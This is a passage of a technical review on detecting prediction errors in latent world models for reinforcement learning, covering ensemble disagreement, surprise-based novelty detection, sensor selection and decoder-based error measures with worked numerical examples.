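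But a policy that learns from predicted rewards also tends to find actions whose rewards the model overestimates, and this could produce the same result without any attraction. The open-loop rollouts could help separate the two explanations, because the policy chose their actions from real images, but Berger and colleagues report reward errors only for the other two types of rollout.

### How much the comparison with physical states shows

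For contrast, Berger and colleagues show a rollout from an Infoprop ensemble on a similar cheetah-like robot. The rollout started from an unfamiliar state and became unstable, with high disagreement and growing error. They picked this single example because it had the highest average disagreement over the whole rollout, so it shows how such a model can fail, but not how often disagreement and error rise together.

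Singh's results for the four-legged robot are more mixed. Disagreement ranked errors very well over 100 steps, but its size hardly reflected the accumulated error. The true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, but after 100 steps it did so only 4.6% of the time. One reason is that the released model feeds the members' average back to all of them at every step, so their disagreement reflects only the latest prediction. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%.

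Berger and colleagues' ensemble has the same limitation, because all five networks start each prediction from the same imagined latent. A score for one step can't be expected to equal an error that has built up over 50. A running total like Infoprop's would be a fairer test, but they don't report one. Judging by their results, the total would rise at about the same rate in every rollout once disagreement had settled at the familiar level. It might then reflect little more than the number of steps, so one would have to compare it with a step counter, as Singh did.

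### Extreme starts and an imperfect decoder

Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, so disagreement was bound to be high there. Physical error was also high at those starts, which confirms that the high disagreement corresponded to real error. But the experiment can't show how often disagreement is low at a start where it should be high. If the encoder represents a wet table as a dry one, the rollout begins from a familiar latent, so disagreement would be low and that start would not have been among the ten chosen. A better test would put the robot into poses that its policy never reaches, regardless of the ensemble's disagreement there.

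The selection also exaggerates the fall in disagreement. Each model's ten starts were the most extreme of tens of thousands of latents, so disagreement would usually be lower at the next step even without attraction. The selection effect can't explain why the physical error grows, or why disagreement stays low as it grows.

The ensemble's prediction target also matters. An RSSM computes its next memory from the current latent and action before any new image arrives, so an ensemble that predicts the memory learns to imitate the RSSM's own recurrent network. Like the imitators in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, it can't reveal that network's errors. An ensemble that predicts the features of the next image, like Plan2Explore's, might behave differently over 50 steps.

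The plots of the attraction are only suggestive, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. For the Gaussian model, they reduce 230 coordinates to two, so a rollout that appears to reach familiar latents could be far from them in the other 228. The fall in disagreement is better evidence that the latents become familiar, but it is measured with the same ensemble whose reliability is in question.

The state decoder adds its own errors, especially for unfamiliar latents. It probably doesn't cause the growing error, because the same decoder was accurate in posterior-informed rollouts from familiar starts, and the latents in the other rollouts seem to become more familiar over time. But Berger and colleagues also use decoded joint angles in the simulation, so some of the reference runs may start from a slightly wrong pose.

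Part of the growing error may be harmless. A predicted walker that is half a stride behind the real one has its legs in the wrong places but walks equally well. Sampling also adds to the error, because each rollout draws its latents at random while the simulator follows a single course. To measure latent rollout consistency, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 sampled DreamerV3 rollouts before comparing them with reality, which removes most of this effect. The overestimated rewards in *Biased Dreams* suggest that its errors involve more than a delay, since a delay alone would be unlikely to make rewards systematically too high.

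### What could cause the attraction

Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how models in the variational autoencoder family, including the RSSM, learn their latents. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem. They propose restructuring the latent space, using other kinds of latent, or making inference more exact, for instance with Becker and Neumann's smoothing. One could test the last idea by training an RSSM and a VRKN on the same recordings and starting both from the same unusual poses. The test would check whether disagreement still falls as the error grows.

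A simpler explanation is that an RSSM generates the random part of each new latent from scratch, and its training targets are always latents of recorded images. Many models of measured states instead predict only the change from the current state. If a robot in a strange pose moves by an ordinary amount, its pose is still strange, whereas a network that outputs the whole next latent may output the latent of an ordinary pose. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) predicts changes but normalizes the network's internal features, which limits the drift to a fixed amount per step. This suggests that the runaway errors of physical-state models also depend on the architecture. Training otherwise identical models to predict either the change or the whole next state would show how much this choice matters.

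The same paper argues that five ensemble members are too few for long rollouts and uses 100. More members would make the estimate of disagreement at each latent more precise, but the estimate would still be low if the rollout has reached a latent where all the members agree.

One could measure attraction directly by starting two rollouts from different latents, applying the same actions to both and tracking the distance between them. If the predicted bodies converge while the simulated ones stay apart, the model is erasing a real difference. The comparison with the simulator is necessary because real systems can converge too. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models and found that errors on a spinning task fell late in the rollout, probably because the object had come to rest. Over long rollouts, one model's error grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew less. The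 paper suggests that those three may gradually lose information about the starting situation, which would be consistent with attraction.

Not every latent model drifts toward familiar latents. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its dynamics model to predict the value of future situations, without requiring the predicted latents to match the encoder's. In successful runs through a simulated maze, the imagined latents left the region of the encoded ones. An ensemble might disagree strongly about such latents even though the plan is good, which is the opposite of the failure in *Biased Dreams*.

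### Filtering rollouts by disagreement

Despite these problems, agents can benefit from using disagreement during imagined rollouts. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a Plan2Explore-style ensemble of five small predictors to DreamerV3 and uses the variance across their predictions both as an exploration bonus and to filter imagined rollouts.

The filter compares each rollout with others at the same depth. For every step $t$, it keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the disagreement, and it marks a step as risky if

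$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

If at least a quarter of a rollout's steps are risky, the filter discards the rollout and the policy doesn't learn from it. DreamerV3's rollouts have 16 steps, so four risky steps are enough. Suppose disagreement at step 8 averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a rollout's disagreement at that step is 0.15, the step counts as risky, and the filter discards the rollout if at least three other steps are also risky.

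Liu and colleagues compared the method with DreamerV3 and others, using five training runs per task:

| Measure | DreamerV3 | With bonus and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator: reward | 375 | 476 |
| Driving simulator: distance | 391 m | 502 m |
| Driving simulator: crash intensity | 2,449 | 3,064 |
| Six control tasks: average score | 457 | 608 |
| Atari game Road Runner: score | 9,972 | 19,442 |

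The method also beat DreamerV3 on the four other Atari games and on navigation in two sizes of maze. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose control tasks and games on which DreamerV3 does relatively badly, so the average gain on other tasks may be smaller. Crash intensity rose roughly in proportion to distance, so the agent drove further but no more safely per metre.

In the driving simulator, the filter improved the reward even without the exploration bonus, which is the clearest evidence that it helps. Setting a separate threshold for each step worked better than using one threshold for all steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that average disagreement rises steadily along the rollout, which they observed on all four benchmarks.

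That rise seems to contradict *Biased Dreams*, where disagreement stayed level or fell, but differences between the two experiments could explain the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues used much shorter rollouts and predicted image features instead of the memory. Unlike Berger and colleagues, they also rewarded the policy for reaching situations where the ensemble disagrees, which would itself push disagreement up.

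The filter would probably miss the failure that Berger and colleagues describe. If disagreement is high for two or three steps and then returns to normal, the rollout gets fewer than four marks and stays in the training data, even though everything after those steps may be wrong. The thresholds are also relative to running averages, so if the model became worse on all rollouts at once, the averages would rise and the filter would discard hardly any more rollouts than before.

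### Looking less far ahead when values are uncertain

Du, Song and colleagues, in *ELVIS* (2026), leave every rollout in place but change how much its later steps count. ELVIS plans 15 steps ahead in an RSSM. Several value networks estimate the future reward from each imagined latent, and their mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ form a score $\mu_t + \beta\sigma_t$. The higher the score, the lower the weight $\lambda_t$ in the return:

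$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1} + \lambda_t\,G_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$ the discount. A low $\lambda_t$ shifts weight from the rest of the rollout to the value networks' estimate. For example, if the predicted reward is 1, the value estimate for the next latent is 10, the return from the rest of the rollout is 14, and $\gamma = 1$, then the return is 14.6 with $\lambda_t = 0.9$ and 13 with $\lambda_t = 0.5$. The $\lambda$ values multiply along the rollout, so if each is 0.5, a reward five steps ahead has a weight of only about 3%.

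ELVIS had a higher average score than TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 on 14 image-based control tasks, and came first or second on every task. Planning 15 steps ahead worked much better than planning five. Performance dropped sharply when Du and colleagues removed the uncertainty score and used a fixed $\lambda$.

The ELVIS paper also reports a test on a real robot, using agents trained only in simulation to spray sand evenly onto a surface. Dust hid parts of the surface from the camera. Over five trials per method, the average roughness was 2.2 mm with ELVIS, 9.3 mm with DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm with TD-MPC2. With ELVIS, wasted sand amounted to 6% of the volume needed to cover the surface, compared with 25% with DreamerV3 and 47% with TD-MPC2. The robot experiment didn't include a version of ELVIS without the uncertainty score, so ELVIS's memory and planner may account for much of this advantage.

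Even in simulation, the results don't isolate the effect of disagreement. The score also rises with the mean value, so $\lambda_t$ is low at a latent with a high mean value even if all the value networks agree. This may by chance protect ELVIS from overoptimistic rollouts, because if attraction leads to latents with high values, the planner gives less weight to everything that follows. But the value networks learn from imagined rollouts in the same RSSM, so its overoptimism may bias all of them.

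### Why a filter can help and still miss large errors

Liu et al. and Du et al. judge their methods mainly by reward, which can improve even if disagreement detects only some of the errors. For example, if 20 of 100 imagined rollouts are badly wrong and a filter discards ten rollouts, including eight of the wrong ones, the share of wrong rollouts in the training data falls from 20% to about 13%. That could well improve the policy. But the filter still misses 12 wrong rollouts, and a safety monitor that accepted every rollout with low disagreement would accept those 12 too.

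The shorter horizon also helps. Both methods look about 15 steps ahead, compared with 50 for Berger and colleagues, so errors have less time to build up and an early warning covers a larger share of the rollout. Limiting the length alone can also work. In *Dreamer-SAC*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent on both real experience and imagined rollouts, and its performance rose and then fell as the rollouts became longer.

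ELVIS also has the advantage of carrying out only the first action of each plan before encoding a new image. It therefore operates similarly to the posterior-informed rollouts, in which errors stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones. An agent that has to commit to 50 steps in advance can't use new images to correct its errors along the way.

A study could connect the two lines of work by measuring the physical error of both the rollouts that Liu and colleagues' filter keeps and those it discards. If the discarded rollouts had clearly larger errors, the filter would be working for the intended reason. The error of the kept rollouts at each step would then show how far ahead an agent can rely on low disagreement.

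## Surprise: comparing the prediction with the next image

An agent that encodes a new image after every action can check its last prediction against what happened. In an RSSM, surprise measures the result of this check. It is the divergence of the posterior, which uses the new image, from the prior, which doesn't:

$$S_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Unlike disagreement, surprise can be measured only after the real next image arrives, which is too late to prevent the action that caused it. But it can detect a change in a familiar situation even when every member of an ensemble agrees.

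Suppose someone glues the robot's cup to the table. The image looks the same as before, so the latent is familiar. All the ensemble members predict that a push will move the cup 10 cm, so disagreement stays low. When the cup doesn't move, the posterior's mean is 10 cm away from the prior's. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the surprise is 50 nats.

Surprise can also expose some of the encoder's mistakes when they lead to wrong predictions. If the encoder represents a wet table as dry, the model might predict that the cup will slide 10 cm. When the cup slides 25 cm instead and the encoder places it correctly, the prediction error shows up as surprise. But a hidden variable that never affects the latent causes no surprise, and a knocked camera may cause it only once.

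Multiplying every latent by ten doesn't change surprise, because it scales both distributions equally. Widening only the prior does change it. If the prior in the example had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the surprise at the glued cup would fall from 50 nats to 2.3. The inflated noise that Becker and Neumann found in RSSMs should therefore make these models less sensitive to change.

### A limit that the model computes itself

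An alarm based on surprise needs a threshold. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) argues against tuning it by hand, because that requires some idea of what changes to expect. Their detector uses the world model to compute a new threshold for every image.

The detector works with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. After each image, the model computes the usual prior and posterior. The detector then replaces the memory $h_t$ with an empty one, $h_0$, and has the model predict the same latent twice more, once with the image and once without it. It treats the image as normal if

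$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big)$$

where $q$ is the posterior. The left side is the surprise. The right side is how much closer the image brings a model without history to the posterior. If the image takes that model further away, the right side is negative, and since surprise can't be negative, the detector raises an alarm immediately.

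Take a latent with one coordinate, in which every distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and suppose the model predicts 0 when it has neither history nor image:

| Case | Mean from history alone | From history and image | From image alone | Surprise | Limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 4.38 | No |
| Image misleads the model without history | 2.8 | 3 | −1 | 0.02 | −3.5 | Yes |
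| Unexpected jump toward 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Unexpected jump away from 0 | 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 17.88 | No |

The last two rows show a weakness of the rule. The jump away from 0 causes more than twice as much surprise as the jump toward it, but the limit rises even more, so the rule raises no alarm. DreamerV2's latent consists of 32 discrete variables instead of one Gaussian, but the limit still depends on how unusual the new latent would be for a model with no history.

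Early in training, surprise exceeds the limit, so the detector flags almost everything. Surprise falls below the limit as the model learns to predict. Zollicoffer and colleagues show that, for a perfectly trained and correctly specified model, the inequality holds whenever the image provides useful information, on average, to the model without history. They call the rule an approximation, not a guarantee. The inequality can also fail when nothing has changed, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't a true distance.

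### Changes injected at test time

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents from images in MiniGrid (small grid-world puzzles), four Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated robots). They changed the environments without retraining the agents. In MiniGrid, for example, a door no longer opened with the right key. In Atari, cars became invisible or enemies disappeared. In the Control Suite, they lengthened the robots' limbs, added noise to the images, or increased friction or damping (the joints' resistance to movement).

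The detector was compared with two others. The first decodes one image from the prior and one from the posterior, and raises an alarm if their average pixel difference exceeds a threshold tuned for each environment. The second, RIQN, is an older method that predicts features of the observation with an ensemble of five models and adds up the deviations over time. It has two settings to tune.

The surprise detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. The image comparison reached 4% in one Atari game and 3% in MiniGrid, while RIQN's rate ranged from 17% to 43% in Atari and was 52% in MiniGrid. Even a rate of 1% per step can be a nuisance, because a robot that acts 20 times a second would have a false alarm every five seconds on average.

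The next table shows how well each method's score separated changed situations from normal ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Where two values appear, the first is for a smaller change and the second for a larger one.

| Change | Surprise | Decoded images | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.938 |
| Boxing: the two players switch places | ≥ 0.99 | 0.915 | 0.380 |
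| Kangaroo: agent moves to another floor | 0.787 | 0.281 | 0.541 |
| Walker: more friction | 0.961 / ≥ 0.99 | 0.943 / 0.962 | 0.700 / 0.722 |
| Walker: image noise | 0.573 / 0.911 | 0.407 / 0.546 | 0.883 / 0.986 |
| Quadruped: more damping | 0.512 / 0.507 | 0.448 / 0.415 | 0.426 / 0.489 |

Surprise detected many visual changes almost perfectly, as well as the walker's altered friction, but it did no better than chance on the quadruped's altered damping. One possible reason is that damping changes each step too little. A shift in the latent of a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds only 0.005 nats to the surprise. The RSSM's memory might also pick up the slower movement from recent images, so that the model starts to predict it. Adding up deviations over many steps could help if the change per step is too small, but RIQN does this and took about as long as the surprise detector to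 raise an alarm in this case, around 100 steps.

These scores measure surprise without applying the limit, so they don't show whether the limit is set correctly. The detection delays suggest that it is often too high. When the simulated humanoid's head grew slightly, surprise had a separation score of 0.925, but the detector took 44 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 18 for the image comparison. When gravity gradually increased in the game SeaQuest, the delays were 46 and 24 steps. RIQN was much faster on most of the cart-and-pole changes, but its false-alarm rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises so many alarms will usually raise one soon after any change.

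The method's performance also depends on the world model. Its separation scores for three changes to Freeway were between 0.681 and 0.876 with IRIS, which uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network, and above 0.98 with DreamerV2.

### An ordinary view that looks new

Surprise can be high for something that has always been in the environment if the model has rarely seen it. In one MiniGrid task, the agent learned to walk from the left side of the map through a door to a goal on the right. It had no reason to turn around, so it rarely saw the back of the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct only if the agent was interacting with the disabled goal. The detector often reacted to the back of the door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49. The image comparison scored 0.46 and RIQN scored 0.21.

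When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, the surprise detector's accuracy rose to 0.91, which supports their explanation that narrow exploration caused the error. They leave open whether an alarm should count as false when the view was always possible but the agent hadn't learned about it. Such an alarm is useful to a robot that has to decide whether to trust its model, but misleading to a technician looking for a fault.

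The entropy of the policy's action choices is high when no action is much more likely than the others. It was only weakly related to surprise throughout training, so it can't replace the detector.

### Small changes and averages

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, have DreamerV3 predict 16 steps ahead instead of one, then compare the decoded predictions with the real observations. This gives small effects time to build up, but delays the full comparison by 16 steps. When they tripled the gear ratio of a simulated arm's elbow, the average error more than doubled, and the largest discrepancy was in the elbow's rotation speed. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, often even though individual variables clearly deviated.

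Averaging the prediction error over all variables can hide a peak in the error of one variable. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) put socks on the rear wheels of a physical model car to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The average prediction error hardly changed, although the error in the car's rotation speed had a clear peak.

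Both studies mostly use measured states, but an RSSM's surprise has a similar problem because it sums the contributions of all the latent variables. Suppose there are 32 variables whose contributions normally fluctuate independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The total then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 nats. A change that adds 2 nats to one variable's contribution is four standard deviations for that variable but less than one for the total. Monitoring each variable separately would detect the change sooner, but would also raise more false alarms because there are 32 variables to check.

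### Choosing the sensors with the least surprise

High surprise can also mean that a sensor has failed. In their December 2025 study of failing sensors, Zollicoffer and colleagues found that DreamerV3's surprise grows with the strength of the noise in its inputs, and they use this to decide which sensors the agent should ignore. If $X$ is the set of sensor readings and $A$ a subset of it, the agent uses the subset whose posterior is closest to the prior:

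$$A^* = \arg\min_{A \subseteq X}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, A)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Seven sensors have 127 non-empty subsets. A faster version computes the surprise for each sensor alone, ranks the sensors, and then switches them off one by one, starting with the most surprising. It keeps the latent that had the least surprise along the way. This takes about two evaluations per sensor, and in the driving tests it usually performed about as well as trying every subset.

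A missing sensor would by itself raise an ordinary world model's surprise. The researchers therefore hide random sensors during training so the model learns to work with whichever ones remain.

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five failed sensors, and Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots navigate around hazards using three overlapping camera views. At least one sensor always kept working. The method generally scored highest among the agents with failed sensors, and its performance declined only mildly as more sensors failed. An ordinary DreamerV3 agent often scored near or below zero. With Gaussian noise, the method did about as well as an agent that had trained on such noise. These comparisons include the effect of training the method with hidden sensors, but another agent trained with hidden sensors, without a rule for choosing among them, did worse.

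### A sensor that agrees with a wrong prediction

The rule assumes that the prediction is more trustworthy than a sensor that contradicts it. Suppose a car's model gives a 1% probability to a pedestrian stepping into the lane, and a pedestrian does so. One camera works and shows the pedestrian. The other has frozen on an earlier image of an empty lane. If each image leaves the model certain of what it shows, the surprises are

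$$-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6 \text{ nats} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

The rule selects the frozen camera. The next prediction starts from the latent with the empty lane, so the working camera will probably look wrong again.

The rule also favors uninformative sensors. With exact inference, the average surprise equals the information that the readings give about the latent, so removing a sensor never raises it. A camera pointed at a blank wall would hardly ever cause surprise. If the agent could ignore every sensor and keep its prior, surprise would be zero, and the rule would always choose this option. The method lets designers require certain sensors, which prevents this extreme case but doesn't remove the preference for uninformative ones.

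The driving experiments mostly injected glare, noise and similar faults, which make sensor readings conflict with a good prediction. Of the faults tested, delayed images most resemble the frozen camera. On all three driving tasks, scores fell almost steadily as the delay grew, although the method still avoided the ordinary agent's abrupt failures. A delayed image of moving traffic usually contradicts the prediction, so the rule can often detect it. The driving tests didn't isolate the dangerous case, in which an outdated image coincides with an unexpected event.

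A test in the survival game Crafter did change the world's behavior. The agent received six representations of the same scene, such as a colour image, a greyscale image and a map of dangers. In one version, harmless cows began to attack like zombies. In another, the grass turned bright yellow. Switching off surprising representations one after another helped more with the yellow grass, which affected only a few of them. Keeping a single representation tended to help more when a change affected many of them. Higher game scores don't show that the agent had detected the cows' new behavior.

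### Ignoring the image and trusting the prediction

An agent with only one camera can ignore the image and continue from its prior. In their main experiments, Zollicoffer and colleagues base this decision on reconstruction error rather than surprise. The model reconstructs the image without any history, and the agent accepts the image if the average pixel error is less than five standard deviations above its normal level. Otherwise, the agent replaces the image with a reconstruction that uses history and repeats the test. If that fails too, the agent ignores the image and acts on the prediction.

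While the agent ignores images, it relies on an imagined rollout, and its latent state can drift from the real situation. On CARLA's four-lane task, increasing the share of corrupted images reduced scores more than making the corruption stronger. This is consistent with drift, since with fewer usable images the agent has fewer chances to correct it. The method still scored highest under every type of corruption tested.

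A further test required the agent to carry out a prescribed response, such as pulling over, in an unfamiliar situation:

| Agent | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No prescribed response | 72 | 100% |
| Prescribed response, ordinary latent | 266 | 63% |
| Prescribed response, filtered latent | 390 | 8% |

The filter kept the unfamiliar images from corrupting the latent, so the agent could complete a manoeuvre it already knew. Zollicoffer and colleagues present this as a conservative response. Someone still has to decide when to pull over, and the agent has to stop before its prediction drifts too far.

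They also tried using surprise to decide which images to reject. With 75% of the images corrupted, average scores on the four-lane task ranged from 72 to 276 across five types of corruption, and the standard deviation was always larger than the average. With a classifier trained to recognize Gaussian noise, the score was 572 on that noise, but between −188 and −578 on colour distortion, jitter and glare. Surprise therefore worked better on unfamiliar types of corruption, but not reliably.

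Even a clean image can cause high surprise if the prediction has drifted. Suppose a cart is at 2.0 m but the prediction has drifted to 1.5 m, with standard deviations of 0.1 m. A clean image then causes a surprise of 12.5 nats. If the agent rejects it, the drift continues and the next clean image may cause even more surprise. A test that doesn't use history avoids this problem, but it will accept a frozen image or one from a knocked camera if the image looks ordinary on its own.

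### Three causes of the same surprise

The two studies by Zollicoffer and colleagues interpret surprise in opposite ways. In the first, it means that the environment has changed and the agent may need to stop. In the second, it means that a sensor is wrong and the agent should ignore it. Ordinary randomness is a third possibility. Suppose the model predicts that the cup will slide 10 cm, the encoder then places it at 16 cm, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 2 cm:

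| Cause | Real slide | Encoded slide | Surprise | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare makes the encoder misplace the cup | 10 cm | 16 cm | 4.5 nats | Ignore the image |
| The table is wet | 16 cm | 16 cm | 4.5 nats | Update the model |
| An unusually long but normal slide | 16 cm | 16 cm | 4.5 nats | Carry on |

The prior and posterior are the same in all three cases, so no function of these two distributions can distinguish them.

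Repeated trials help to identify randomness. If one push in 100 normally tips the cup over, even a perfect model has a surprise of 4.6 nats each time it tips. One tip is no reason for an alarm, but ten in 100 pushes would be. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) accounts for expected randomness in its score by giving prediction errors less weight where the model predicts more spread. It also checks an estimate of the robot's current dynamics against a separate threshold, which can help to identify a change in dynamics. However, AWARE predicts the robot's state directly. In a model that learns from pixels, a misread image could distort the estimated dynamics as well.

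The timing of surprise is less conclusive. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the prediction error peaked, then returned to its usual level once the drone regained its balance. A knocked camera can produce the same pattern even though only the view has moved. A second sensor with independent faults could distinguish the two cases. If the drone's motion sensor also registers a jolt, the drone probably did move. Choosing the least surprising sensor would ignore this agreement, because both sensors contradict the prediction.

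A model's uncertainty about its prediction can be equally ambiguous. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on normal runs and used the spread of its predicted latents as a warning score. In the simulated Push-T task, the score generally rose both when they recoloured the block and when they reduced its friction. The score could serve as a general warning, but it doesn't indicate on its own whether the block looks different or moves differently.

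In models without a posterior, the counterpart of surprise is latent prediction error, which can rise more with a change in appearance than with a change in physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested DINO-WM with a colour change and a reversed action that altered the pixels by the same amount. The colour change raised the error by 0.050 and the reversed action by 0.003.

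Another experiment used rendered videos of a ball falling above either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform, which is impossible over the opening, or kept falling, which is impossible through the platform. V-JEPA 2, a large video model that predicts latents, had a higher average error when the ball stopped, with or without a platform below it, so on the solid platform the possible outcome caused more error than the impossible one. An error threshold chosen on separate scenes had a balanced accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, and flagged about 69% of the possible events. The experiment covers only one simple scene and a model that doesn't compute the RSSM's surprise, but it shows that a large error doesn't always mean something physically unusual has happened.

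## What the decoder can reveal about error

Surprise and latent prediction error both compare one latent with another. A decoder lets researchers compare a prediction with the real image or a measured position instead. Researchers compute at least three quantities with decoders, and each responds to different failures.

### Reconstruction, prediction and decoder uncertainty

In the notation of the basic inequality, the three quantities are:

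- Reconstruction error is the difference between an image the model has just seen and the decoder's version of it, $x_t - D(z_t)$.
- The error of a decoded prediction is the difference between the next image and the decoder's version of the predicted latent, $x_{t+1} - D(\hat z_{t+1})$. Like surprise, it has to wait for the next image.
- Decoder uncertainty is doubt about what a latent looks like. One can estimate it by training several decoders and comparing their outputs for the same latent. This needs no image, so it works during an imagined rollout.

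Suppose the robot pushes a cup across a wet table and the cup stops after 25 cm. For simplicity, three decoders output the cup's position. They all give 24 cm from the latent of the new image, but 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 cm from the predicted latent. The reconstruction error is 1 cm, the error of the decoded prediction is 15 cm and the decoder uncertainty is about 0.1 cm.

| What fails | Reconstruction error | Error of the decoded prediction | Decoder uncertainty |
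|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder drops a visible object | Rises | Usually rises | Stays low |
| The dynamics model predicts the wrong familiar latent | Unchanged | Rises | Stays low |
| The dynamics model predicts a latent unlike any in training | Unchanged | Usually rises | Should rise |
| The decoder draws familiar latents badly | Rises | Usually rises | Rises only if the decoders differ |

An RSSM separates these cases less cleanly, because its decoder also receives the memory, which earlier prediction errors can corrupt.

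The evidence on decoder uncertainty comes mostly from small image models. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) trains several decoders with one encoder, using a randomly chosen decoder for each batch. On handwritten digits, the decoders generally differed more as the latent moved away from the training latents. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) samples its decoders by dropout. Their uncertainty was similar for training images, new test images and random latents from the model's prior, but clearly different for latents drawn from a distribution 20 times as wide. So decoder uncertainty can detect a latent that is far from those seen in training, but it would probably miss the rollouts in *Biased Dreams*, which drift toward familiar latents.

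A single decoder's predicted variance is a poor measure of uncertainty. PlaNet's decoder has a fixed variance, which carries no information about uncertainty. If the decoder learns its variance, the training objective can reward overconfidence. When a pixel's predicted value is exactly right, each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation raises the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats, without limit. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) describes how the variance collapses as a result, and trains the decoder to be uncertain on artificial, unfamiliar latents.

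A decoder can also give latent distances a meaningful scale. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the distance between two latents by how much the decoded next state changes along the path between them, and uses this distance to approximate model error. Like the bound with the decoder's Lipschitz constant, this distance doesn't depend on the scale of the latent, but it still excludes any differences that the encoder has dropped.

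### A sharp picture of the wrong future

A good decoder will turn a wrong latent into a sharp, plausible image if that latent resembles those seen in training. *LePlanner* (2026), which plans with a frozen LeWM, shows how to find the source of such an error. It compares the real frame with two decoded images, one from the encoder's latent for that frame and one from the predicted latent. This separates reconstruction error from prediction error, the two parts of the basic inequality. The paper attributes all reconstruction error to the decoder, although the encoder would also cause it by dropping a detail.

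In a task where an agent has to move between two rooms, the decoder's squared error was 324 times smaller than that of always drawing the average image. In one rollout, the prediction was accurate for the first block of actions, but then the decoded prediction showed the agent stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent went through the doorway. The image decoded from the encoder's latent matched the real frame throughout, so the error came from the dynamics model. On Push-T, the decoder was only 3.7 times better than the average image on new frames, so a blurred block in a decoded prediction is weak evidence about the dynamics model.

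This comparison works only if the decoder was trained only on encoded images. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also trained its decoder on predicted latents, with the true future image as the target. Images decoded from predicted latents had only about 2.4 times the squared error of images decoded from encoded ones, and the paper concludes that a complete loss of visual information probably didn't cause the planner's failures. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result is weaker evidence that the predictions were accurate. If the dynamics model's errors follow a pattern, the decoder can learn to correct them and produce the right image from a wrong latent.

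### A new object that looks easy

Suppose someone gives the robot a cup with a round bottom. Its colour and outline resemble those of familiar cups, so the model reconstructs it well. But the dynamics model was trained only on cups that slide, and this one rolls. Reconstruction error stays low before and after the push. A rule like the one Zollicoffer and colleagues used, which accepts any image that reconstructs well, would accept images of this cup.

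Domberg and Schildbach assume that an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so that reconstruction error indicates distance from the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this assumption can fail completely. Suppose a linear autoencoder is trained on pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 1. The encoder keeps the average of each pair, and the decoder outputs that average twice. The pair (1000, 1000) is far from the training data, yet its reconstruction is perfect. The much closer pair (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), with an error of about 0.7. Bouman and Heskes also found anomalies that nonlinear autoencoders reconstructed perfectly, in tables of measurements and in real images.

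High reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning, but low error doesn't show that the situation is familiar, let alone that the dynamics model can predict it. *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (2017) proposed judging video by how well a model predicts the next frame instead of how well it reconstructs the current one. This method would detect the round cup only after it had started to roll.

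### Why pixel error neglects small objects

Suppose a ball covers nine pixels of a 64 by 64 greyscale image with values between 0 and 1. If the decoder leaves out only the ball and each of those nine pixels is wrong by 0.5, the total squared error is 2.25. If it draws the ball perfectly but every background pixel is wrong by 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice, the total is about 3.7. Training on squared error therefore favors the image without the ball.

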